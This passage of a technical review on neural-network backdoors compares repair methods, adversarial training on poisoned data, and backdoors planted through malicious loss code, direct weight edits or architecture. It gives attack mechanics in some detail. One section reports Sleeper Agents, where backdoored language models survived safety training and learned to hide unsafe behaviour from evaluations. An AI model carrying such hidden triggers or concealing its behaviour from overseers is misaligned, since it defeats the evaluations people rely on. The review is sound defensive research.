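| Adap-Blend | 92.7% | 91.2% | 22.4% |

After the repair, none of the 12 attacks succeeded more than 24% of the time on CIFAR-10. The repair lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.9 points for the attacks in the table. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, BadNets poisoning lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, so removing the backdoor can lower accuracy more than planting it did. Fine-tuning a clean model on so few images might lower its accuracy by a similar amount.

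FT-SAM was less reliable on other data. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, Narcissus succeeded 81.3% of the time before repair and 83.4% after. The default settings also reduced accuracy from around 80% to 46.5%, so Xu and colleagues shortened the fine-tuning. On German traffic signs, Xu and colleagues reduced BadNets' success rate from 100% to 0.5%, but Iwahana and colleagues found that it stayed at 100% after the same method.

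Iwahana and colleagues' method takes the short shift that identifies the attacker's class, adds it to the model's responses to clean images, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway. This makes the model resist the movement that the trigger causes. Averaged over six attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4% and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM did slightly better, with 2.0% and 92.9%. On traffic signs, Iwahana and colleagues' method did clearly better, with an average attack success rate of 2.4% compared with 34.1% for FT-SAM.

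Lukas and Kerschbaum proposed a repair that makes a model's internal representations as different as possible from those of a frozen copy while preserving its accuracy on trusted images. The repair lowered accuracy by at most 2%. It needed 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% on ImageNet (more than 30,000 images). They point out that resetting all the weights would also remove any backdoor, so attack success after a repair means little unless accuracy is also reported.

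### What repair can show about where the backdoor sits

If removing a few channels stops a backdoor and leaves normal accuracy high, the backdoor in that model needed at least some of those channels. This is stronger evidence than a high trigger-activated change alone, because a channel can respond strongly to the trigger without affecting the label, as the corner channel would if $c$ were 0.

The removed channels may only pass on a signal from earlier layers that detect the trigger, so the result doesn't show that these channels contain the whole backdoor. In the toy network, setting either $v$ or $c$ to zero stops the attack, so stopping it at one of them doesn't show which one holds the backdoor. Xu and colleagues also used the trigger to choose the channels and looked for a threshold that worked. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels would show how much of the effect depended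 on that choice.

To show that a set of channels is *sufficient* to produce the attacker's label, a researcher would have to activate them on clean images and check whether the model gives that label. CLIBE does something similar by changing weights, but it searches for any change that works, so the one it finds may produce the label through a different mechanism from the real trigger.

Fine-tuning provides weaker evidence about where a backdoor is located because it can alter every weight. Xu and colleagues found that FT-SAM changed a few channels of a BadNets model much more than the others. This is consistent with a backdoor concentrated in a few channels, but it doesn't establish that those changes disabled the backdoor.

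There is also little evidence that a high Lipschitz bound can substitute for trigger-activated change. Tajalli and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.05 between the two across their models, and Iwahana and colleagues report that the results of existing methods for finding backdoor channels often don't match trigger-activated change. Some of those methods still stop attacks, perhaps because a backdoor's path through the network can be cut at any of several points.

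A low attack success rate after repair shows that the tested trigger no longer works at the tested strength. If a repair reduced $c$ from 8 to 3, the toy network would correctly recognise every frog with the original patch. But the corner channel would still respond to the patch, and a patch twice as bright would again make the network classify the frog as a bird.

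## Experiments with adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, has blocked backdoors in some experiments and strengthened them in others. It might be expected to block them because a trigger is a change to an input. In most of the experiments, it has also lowered clean accuracy by much more than poisoning usually does.

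### The min-max objective on a poisoned set

A developer may use adversarial training without knowing that someone has poisoned the data. With $n$ clean samples and $m$ poisoned ones, the objective becomes:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n+m}\left[\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} \ell\big(F_\theta(T(x_j)+\delta),\, t\big)\right]$$

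The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps that increase the model's loss, and after each one it pulls the image back within the limit $\epsilon$, called the budget.

The second sum trains the network to output $t$ even after the search has altered a triggered image. This makes the backdoor robust if the search can't erase the trigger, but if it can, the network has no reliable feature to associate with $t$.

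Adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy even without poison. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe an inherent tension between robustness and accuracy. To illustrate one way it can arise with an invented example, suppose a network has to tell dogs ($y=1$) from frogs ($y=-1$). The animal's outline gives a signal of $y$ in 90% of images and $-y$ in the rest. There are also 100 faint texture signals, each equal to $0.25y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the textures reduces the noise to 0.1, so the sign of the average is correct 99.4% of the time.

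If the search can move every signal by up to 0.5, it can shift the texture average from $0.25y$ to $-0.25y$, and a network that relies on textures is then correct only 0.6% of the time. The outline signal still has the right sign in 90% of images, because a shift of 0.5 can't reverse a signal of size 1. Adversarial training therefore favours the outline, and clean accuracy falls from 99.4% to 90%. Like the outline, a bold patch in the corner of an image survives small perturbations.

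### A weak backdoor that became a strong one

In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks on poisoned data, one normally and the other with adversarial training. They used a deliberately weak clean-label attack that added a patch to the bottom right corner of some images of the target class. The patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet.

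The stated poisoning rate was 5% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class. One ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the poisoned share there was presumably also half of the class, or about 0.05% of the whole set. The perturbation budget was 0.3 of the brightness range on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Data set and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Backdoor success |
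|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The 16.9-point accuracy gap between the two ImageNet networks comes from the change in training method, since both were trained on poisoned data. Weng and colleagues had no network trained on clean data for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much the poison reduced accuracy. On MNIST, backdoor success almost quadrupled while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, so a stronger backdoor doesn't always come with a large loss of accuracy.

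Adversarial training also raised the backdoor's success rate in the many other variations tested. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%. On ImageNet, placing the patch in a random corner made almost no difference to the adversarially trained network.

In Weng and colleagues' supplementary experiments, a gentler form of adversarial training, with a one-step search, had smaller effects on ImageNet, where clean accuracy was 65.2% and backdoor success was 18.8%. Doubling the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 network recovered some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, raising it from 79.3% to 83.7%, but did not weaken the backdoor, which still worked 99.8% of the time.

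### Why a stable trigger gains

Weng and colleagues explain the result by the features each network uses. Ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. An adversarially trained network relies less on these patterns and more on large, stable features. The trigger is stable and always appears with the target label, so the network learns it easily.

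Their direct evidence is thin, consisting of maps that show which pixels most affected the prediction for a clean and a poisoned ImageNet picture. They also tested a trigger that removes the blue from a small region, which they regard as a fragile feature. Adversarial training raised this trigger's success rate too, from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10, so how stable people judge a feature to be can't be the whole explanation.

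The size of the training error suggests a more specific mechanism. In the earlier example of a clean-label attack, a correctly labelled dog with the trigger left an error of only 0.02. If the inner search obscures the dog until confidence drops to 50%, the error rises to 0.5, which is 25 times as large, and the model can still use the patch to reduce it. Turner and colleagues perturbed their clean-label images once, before training, for much the same reason. Adversarial training computes a new perturbation at every step, so the attacker doesn't have to perturb the images.

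This mechanism applies most clearly to correctly labelled poison. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) recommended a similarly narrow interpretation, that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers consistent with the image's class. A dirty-label patch often works almost every time under ordinary training, so adversarial training can do little to raise its success rate.

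Weng and colleagues also tried to filter out the poisoned images. With a dirty-label patch and ordinary training on CIFAR-10, 82% of the images removed by spectral signatures were poisoned, as were 100% of those removed by activation clustering. With the clean-label patch and adversarial training, the figures were 50% and 48%. Half of the target class carried the patch, so removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well. However, the two settings differed in both labels and training method, and the correct labels may account for much of the difference.

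On ImageNet, activation clustering reduced backdoor success from 65.4% to 11.9%. But it also discarded so many clean images of the target class that the network correctly classified only 8% of that class's test images, compared with 38% without the filter.

### Changing what the search can do

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, challenged the idea that adversarial training generally strengthens backdoors. (They are a different team from the Gao and colleagues who wrote the 2020 review.) They varied the kind of change the inner search could make as well as its size:

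- $L_\infty$ training limits the change to each colour value.
- $L_2$ training limits the overall size of the change.
- Spatial training moves pixels around, much as WaNet's warp does.
- Perceptual training limits the change in a network's internal representation of the image.

The experiments used ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data poisoned by four attacks. Poisoned images made up 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set for the clean-label patch and label-consistent attacks, and 5% for Blend and WaNet.

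With $L_\infty$ training on CIFAR-10, the patch attack's success rate rose with the perturbation budget and reached 100% at 12/255, consistent with Weng and colleagues' findings. At 16/255 it fell to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Spatial training stopped the patch attack at the smallest budget tested, with accuracy around 84%. Spatial training largely failed against Blend, which $L_\infty$ training stopped at 4/255. $L_p$, spatial and perceptual training each suppressed WaNet easily.

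A comparison with random distortion on CIFAR-10 shows that the search itself mattered. The random distortion was set so that clean accuracy was roughly equal in the two cases.

| Trigger and training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch, random movement of pixels | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Patch, spatial adversarial training | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blend, ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
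| Blend, random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blend, $L_\infty$ adversarial training | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined $L_\infty$ and spatial perturbations. Across seven attack variants on CIFAR-10, the average backdoor success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, though a blended random pattern still worked 22.9% of the time.

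This protection lowered average clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.9% to 56.2% on CIFAR-100. The sharpness-aware repair that Xu and colleagues tested usually lowered clean accuracy by one to three points on CIFAR-10, but it needs some clean images, while the combined training works on the poisoned set alone.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack for an attacker who knows about the adversarial training. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against adversarial training. But its success rate never exceeded 49% against ordinary training either, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

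### Which triggers survive

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the trigger is compared with the budget. Suppose a channel detects a trigger by adding up the changes it makes to $k$ colour values, each counted in the trigger's direction. If $t_i$ is the change to value $i$, the channel's response is $\sum|t_i|$. A search that can move each value by $\epsilon$ can reduce that response by at most $k\epsilon$, which is this share of the total:

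$$\frac{k\epsilon}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|t_i|} = \frac{\epsilon}{\text{average change per affected value}}$$

Tajalli and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 give rough values for the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). The calculation assumes a nine-pixel BadNets patch with three colour values per pixel.

| Trigger | Values affected | Sum of changes | Average change | Share the search can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
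| BadNets patch | 27 | 13 | 0.48 | 7% |
| Blend | 3,072 | 230 | 0.075 | 42% |
| WaNet | 3,072 | 47 | 0.015 | all of it |

The adversarial search can barely alter the patch, but it can cancel much of the Blend trigger and all of the WaNet trigger. It can also add a trigger-like haze to clean images, which training then teaches the network to classify correctly. Gao and colleagues explain the success of spatial training against patches differently: moving the pixels can scramble a small checkerboard.

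Whether $L_\infty$ training suppresses a trigger depends on the average change to the values the trigger affects, which is not quite the same as how faint the trigger looks to people. People in Nguyen and Tran's test caught the blended trigger more often than the patch, yet $L_\infty$ training suppresses the blended trigger but not the patch.

Weng et al. and Gao et al. agree for patches and moderate $L_\infty$ budgets. They disagree at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where Weng et al. still found 100% backdoor success, with 62.8% clean accuracy. Weng et al. poisoned ten times as many images and used a different network. The poisoning rate is the more likely reason for the disagreement, given other evidence that adversarial training works better against patches when few images carry them. The calculation above doesn't explain it, because even this budget cancels only 13% of the patch.

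An experiment by Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, is harder to reconcile with the other results. Under ordinary training, their patch succeeded every time, even at a poisoning rate of 5%. Under PGD-based adversarial training, it succeeded at most 5% of the time at every rate tested. The adversarially trained network's error on its own training set rose from 2% without poison to 7% at the 5% rate and 33% at the highest rate. Training error would rise roughly in step with the poisoning rate, as it did here, if the network gave the poisoned images their true labels instead of the attacker's. Judging by the low clean error, their classification task was much easier than CIFAR-10, which may have helped the network resist the patch.

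### Filtering first, then adversarial training

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, turned the stubbornness of patches into a way to find them. Their method, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has three stages:

1. Train a network briefly in the ordinary way on the whole data set, poison included.
2. Search for a small perturbation of each training image, usually within 2/255, that changes the network's answer. Discard the images that resist, because a strong trigger may be holding their label in place.
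3. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images, with $L_\infty$ adversarial training at 8/255.

They tested seven attacks, including Trojan, which uses a fixed patch; IAB, which varies its pattern from image to image; and SSBA, which hides a different faint trigger in each image. The clean-label attack altered half of the images in the target class, and the other attacks poisoned 10% of the data. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. "Poison left" is the poisoned share of the images that remained after filtering.

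| Attack | Success, adversarial training alone | Poison left | Success, filter and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Trojan | 100% | 0.06% | 1.4% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| IAB | 99.8% | 0.32% | 6.9% |
| Blend | 3.4% | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| SSBA | 7.6% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| WaNet | 3.6% | 11.5% | 3.3% |

The filter removes nearly all the images with bold local patterns but leaves the whole-image triggers, which adversarial training then suppresses. Most of the final protection against BadNets comes from the filter, since ordinary training on the filtered images also kept the attack's success rate down to 4.5%. Stopping IAB required both stages, because the poisoned images left after filtering (0.32%) were still enough for ordinary training to produce a backdoor that worked 99.9% of the time.

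Patches can survive adversarial training alone in attacks with wrong labels as well as in clean-label attacks. Wrongly labelled BadNets and Trojan images produced backdoors that worked at least 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training became more effective against patches as the poisoning rate fell, which supports the idea that the poisoning rate explains the conflict at 16/255.

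### Separating the two losses of accuracy

Zhao and Wressnegger ran adversarial training on data with no poison, a control that Weng and colleagues lacked. The closest available figures for ordinary training on clean data come from networks trained on the filtered data, averaged over the seven attacks. The filtered sets are smaller than the originals and sometimes still contain poison, so the averages may slightly understate what such training achieves.

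| Data set | Ordinary training, filtered data | Adversarial training, no poison | Adversarial training, poisoned data, average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.1% | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.5% | 41.6% | 41.7% |

By this estimate, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 10 points on CIFAR-10, 7 on traffic signs and 16 on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding poison changes the average by about a tenth of a point. Nearly all of the loss in these experiments therefore comes from adversarial training and would have occurred with clean data.

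The effect on accuracy varied between attacks. WaNet lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, about three standard errors, and by the same amount on Tiny-ImageNet. On all three data sets, the four attacks whose backdoors survived adversarial training had higher average accuracy than the three whose backdoors failed, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on traffic signs and 1.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. This is only suggestive because each attack has one reported figure, but it fits the idea that wrong labels act as noise when a network can't use the trigger.

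*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives fuller results for Manoj and Blum's experiment, and they support the same conclusion. Under adversarial training, the backdoor hardly worked at any poisoning rate, but the error on clean test images still rose from 2% without poison to 3% at moderate rates and 6% at the highest.

Heavy poisoning can lower accuracy much more. With Zhao and Wressnegger's full method on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 83.5% when WaNet poisoned 1% of the images to 72.2% when it poisoned 20%. At the higher rate, the attacker has altered 60% of the training set, including WaNet's noise samples. The 11-point loss is about as large as the reduction from adversarial training itself, though the filter may have contributed by removing clean images.

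### Adversarial training of language models

For language models, adversarial training usually means that testers or another model search for prompts that make the model misbehave, and developers train it to respond properly to them. The search has no perturbation limit $\epsilon$, and the model may already have the backdoor when this training begins.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the unsafe behaviour more effectively and made the models appear safe in evaluations.

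For example, suppose a backdoor responds to any three words of a four-word trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger might stumble on a prompt with three of the words, and developers would then train the model to behave well on it. That training could simply narrow the backdoor so that it responds only to all four words. The testers would find no more failures, but the full trigger would still work.

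In Weng and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, the trigger was in the training data, and the network learned it more strongly because the search could not erase it. With language models, the search finds inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it, and training on them makes the backdoor more selective. If testers found the exact trigger, they could train against it directly.

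## Comparisons with backdoors planted without poisoned data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning data by tampering with the code that computes the training loss, editing the weights of a trained model, or changing the model's architecture. Researchers can use these attacks to test whether a backdoor requires training, and whether models lose accuracy only when the backdoor comes from poisoned data.

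### A malicious training loss

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) studied an attacker who slips a change into the loss computation of a shared code library. The attacker knows the task and roughly what the inputs look like, but never sees the victim's data, the training run or the finished model.

The victim's data set stays clean. During training, the malicious code makes triggered copies of the inputs, gives them the attacker's labels, and mixes their loss with the ordinary one:

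$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = \alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{normal}} + \alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

This has the same form as the poisoned objective, except that the code sets the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, whereas in data poisoning they depend on how many samples are poisoned. The model still learns the backdoor by training on triggered inputs, but an inspector won't find them in the data set.

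A blind attacker can't tune the two weights by trial and error. The code instead computes the gradient of each loss, which gives the direction and strength of its push on the model, and looks for the mixture with the shortest combined gradient:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\,\alpha_1 \ge 0}\; \big\|\alpha_0\nabla\ell_{\text{normal}} + \alpha_1\nabla\ell_{\text{backdoor}}\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \alpha_0+\alpha_1=1$$

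Suppose the normal task's gradient has length 1, the backdoor's has length 3, and the two are at right angles. The best mixture then gives the normal task a weight of $\alpha_0 = 0.9$ and the backdoor a weight of $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, so the backdoor's larger gradient doesn't outweigh the normal task's.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this balancing on a model that reads two-digit numbers, with one trigger that makes it add the digits and another that makes it multiply them. Accuracy on the normal task was 96.0%, compared with 95.8% without a backdoor. With a fixed, equal weight on all three losses, accuracy fell to 94.5%. At least some of the accuracy lost to a backdoor can therefore come from balancing the losses badly.

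Their other experiments used photographs and film reviews.

| Task and trigger | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch, nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned, nine-pixel pattern | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned, single pixel | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned, toy placed in the scene | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |
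| Counting faces, single pixel makes the model identify people | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |
| Film reviews, a director's name makes the review "positive" | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

The largest loss is 0.4 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. For the fine-tuned ImageNet models, the first figure is the accuracy before fine-tuning, so the comparison also includes the effect of five more passes through the data.

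The film-review backdoor reduces accuracy by an amount that balancing cannot remove. Its trigger, the name "Ed Wood", also occurs in unaltered reviews, and the model must misclassify the negative ones for the backdoor to work. If one review in 1,000 mentioned him and half of those were negative, accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that inputs with such a trigger must be rare, because otherwise the model can't perform both tasks well.

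The attack also slows training and uses more memory. A version meant to limit this replaced half of the inputs in a tenth of the batches, or 5% of all inputs. Accuracy on film reviews ranged from 90.4% to 91.2% with this attack and from 90.7% to 91.4% without it.

### Editing the weights directly

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors without a training run. Their attacker has a finished model and a way to pass an altered copy to the victim, for example through a public model repository. The attacker needs only 50 to 250 examples similar to the original training data.

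Many channels in a trained network contribute little to its normal task. The attacker finds some of these by switching channels off and checking whether accuracy falls, then adjusts their weights so that they react strongly to the trigger and only weakly to clean inputs, and finally links them to the target label. In the bird and frog network, the attacker would set the corner channel's weights $v$ and $c$ by hand instead of relying on training to raise them.

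For comparison, Hong and colleagues also planted backdoors by poisoning 5–20% of the training data. The table shows some of their results for accuracy on clean images, rounded to whole percentages. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Network and data | Trigger | No backdoor | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Checkerboard | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Fully connected, SVHN | Square | 81% | 74% | 81% |
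| Convolutional, SVHN | Random pattern | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 92% | 91% | 91% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Inception-ResNet, faces | Watermark | 98% | 98% | 99% |

In the 13 reported pairs of poisoned and handcrafted models, the poisoned model was more accurate seven times, the handcrafted model was more accurate twice, and the two tied four times. Handcrafting lowered accuracy by at most about three points, and every handcrafted backdoor worked at least 96% of the time. Poisoning usually preserved accuracy slightly better, but it also caused the largest single loss of accuracy.

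*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) went further by using no example images. Its method, DFBA, changes a few weights without changing the architecture. In the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, DFBA is the only attack that edits a finished model, and its backdoor worked every time on all four data sets. These are the accuracies on clean images for ResNet18.

| Data set | Classes | Clean model | BadNets, 5% poisoned | DFBA |
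|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 87.7% | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 59.21% | 58.37% | 55.95% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, DFBA lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and BadNets by 0.8. The 2.4-point gap between the two backdoored models is about 3.5 standard errors, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. Cao and colleagues say that DFBA lowers accuracy less than a leading attack that needs data, but that advantage evidently doesn't extend to BadNets on this data set.

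DFBA takes over one channel in each layer, which probably explains the loss of accuracy. The network loses whatever that channel contributed to the normal task, and it isn't trained afterward, so the other channels can't adjust to make up for it. DFBA's losses are larger on the data sets with more classes, perhaps because networks that must separate more classes have fewer channels to spare, but four models are too few to establish this.

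The edit also leaves a much clearer mark in the weights than poisoning does. DFBA's highest channel Lipschitz bound was at least 17.7 on every data set, compared with at most 6.1 for the clean ResNet18 models and at most 10.7 for the poisoned ones. An inspector could easily pick out these models, but weight inspection isn't guaranteed to find every backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient test can reliably tell certain edited models from clean ones.

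### A detector built into the architecture

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, by Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, studies an attacker who controls only the definition of the network, for instance by publishing open-source code that other people reuse. The backdoor itself doesn't need training, so it can work even if the victim supplies clean data and trains every weight from scratch.

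The altered architecture has an extra connection from the original image to a layer near the end of the network. If $h_\theta(x)$ is what that layer would normally receive, the altered network passes on:

$$h_\theta(x) + A(x)$$

The detector $A$ has no trainable weights. It multiplies a measure of how white the pixels in a small region are by a measure of how black they are, so its output is large only where white and black pixels occur together, as in a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard. An earlier version detected a white block, but ordinary white areas could set it off. False alarms lower accuracy, which can lead training to counteract the detector.

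The trigger in this attack makes the network misclassify images but doesn't determine which wrong label it gives. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on triggered images, where low accuracy means the attack works and random guessing gives 10%. They compared three attacks on VGG-11, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
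|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The architectural backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points, or about two standard errors, and BadNets lowered it by 0.2 points. However, each row of the table shows one model chosen from 50 runs. Among the models that scored at least 75% on clean images, Bober-Irizar and colleagues picked the one whose accuracy fell by the largest factor when they added the trigger. They selected more for a strong backdoor than for high accuracy, so the table doesn't show the average loss from each attack.

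They also built a version that forces a label of the attacker's choice, and it succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 after retraining. This version needs an unusual output layer, which makes it easier to spot.

A model will likely lose some accuracy if the detector responds even slightly to ordinary images, but a more selective detector could avoid this. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, which inserts a detector when the finished model is compiled into machine code. The detector reacts only to a very specific binary pattern, and they report that the model's accuracy on clean inputs doesn't change.

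### Retraining from scratch

Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested which backdoors survive when a victim throws away the attacker's weights. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with each of the three attacks, reset all the weights to random values, and retrained the network on IMDB-WIKI, a set of celebrity photographs. They repeated the training 50 times for each attack.

After retraining, the networks with BadNets or handcrafted backdoors were no more sensitive to the trigger than a network that never had a backdoor. The architectural backdoor survived, and its trigger reduced accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing. In one example, the network labelled every triggered face as Will Smith. Accuracy on clean photographs was modestly lower than without the attack.

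The explanation lies in where each backdoor sits. Resetting the weights erases a handcrafted backdoor because it exists nowhere else. The architectural detector has no weights to reset, and its output is close to zero on clean images. For such an image,

$$h_\theta(x) + A(x) \approx h_\theta(x)$$

so the loss, and the push it gives to each weight, is almost the same as in an ordinary network. Clean training therefore does little to counteract the detector.

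This experiment replaced both the backdoored weights and the poisoned data set that produced them. A victim who reset only the weights and trained again on the same poisoned images would plant the backdoor again. A backdoor planted through a malicious loss would also return if the victim reused the training code, which still contains that loss.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Does planting it need training? | What the victim must replace to remove it |
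|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Some training samples | Yes | Weights and poisoned samples |
| Malicious loss | The code that computes the loss | Yes | Weights and loss code |
| Handcrafted or data-free edit | A finished model's weights | No | Weights |
| Malicious architecture | The network's definition | No | Architecture |

Childress and colleagues cite a similar test by Langford and colleagues on ImageNet. After the weights were reset and retrained on clean data, an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with under 2% for BadNets.

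Some architectural backdoors are less durable. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also adapted an automatic network-design program to favour architectures sensitive to a trigger. The effect was too weak to change the predictions much, and fine-tuning removed it within a few passes through the data. They concluded that the detector has to read the image directly and work regardless of the other weights. A defender can look for such a direct connection, or reject any architecture that has one, but it may be easy to miss. According to Childress and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers in Langford and colleagues' study noticed an extra sub-network.

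Evidence on ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from the attacker's weights, is less consistent. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned a German traffic-sign model on Belgian signs, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but the handcrafted one disappeared after a single pass through the data. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned for five passes, and their handcrafted backdoors in the convolutional CIFAR-10 network still worked 88–95% of the time.

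Hong and colleagues had protected their backdoors from fine-tuning by making the chosen channels inactive on clean images, like the corner channel in the toy network. They also fine-tuned on images from the original task, whereas Belgian signs may have activated channels that were inactive on German signs. The handcrafted attack's CIFAR-10 results in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' experiments suggest that it was also weaker there to begin with.

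### How far the costs can be compared

These experiments show that a backdoor can be planted without training and that attacks without poisoned data can also lower accuracy. They are much less useful for ranking the attacks, and Tajalli and colleagues warn against using their own results that way because the attackers have different kinds of access.

An attacker who distributes finished models, unlike one who only supplies data, can make many and release the most accurate. If clean accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the most accurate of 50 models would score about 0.7 points above the average, enough to hide most of the losses that BadNets caused in the table of DFBA results. On Tiny-ImageNet, DFBA lost more accuracy than BadNets even though its attacker had the finished weights, but that attacker had no images on which to measure the loss.

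Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning their handcrafted models after the edit restored the accuracy they had before it, and they suggest that an attacker could do this before handing the model over. The attack would then involve some training, though on clean data.

The baselines also differ. A researcher can compare an edited model with the same model before the edit, which removes the random variation between training runs, but usually has to compare a poisoned model with a clean one from a separate run. The studies used different triggers and different networks, ranging from a VGG-11 with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 to a ResNet18 with nearly 95%. A fairer comparison would use the same network, data and trigger for every attack, give each attacker the same number of attempts, and report the average loss of accuracy over several runs.

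## Evidence from language models and systems in use

An image classifier has one task, so a single accuracy figure can show whether poisoning made it worse. People use language models for many tasks, such as answering questions, writing programs and translating, so researchers use several measures of normal ability. Each measure can miss some kinds of damage.

### Measuring normal ability in a language model

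A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text of $n$ tokens is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice between ten equally likely tokens. If researchers have a poisoned model and a clean one trained in the same way, they can test both on clean text that neither has seen and calculate the relative increase:

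$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}} - 1$$

This measure can pick up very small changes because it averages over a lot of text, but it doesn't show which skill has suffered.

Benchmarks are sets of questions with known answers. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, ARC has school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. They test particular skills, but hundreds or thousands of questions are too few to detect very small losses in accuracy.

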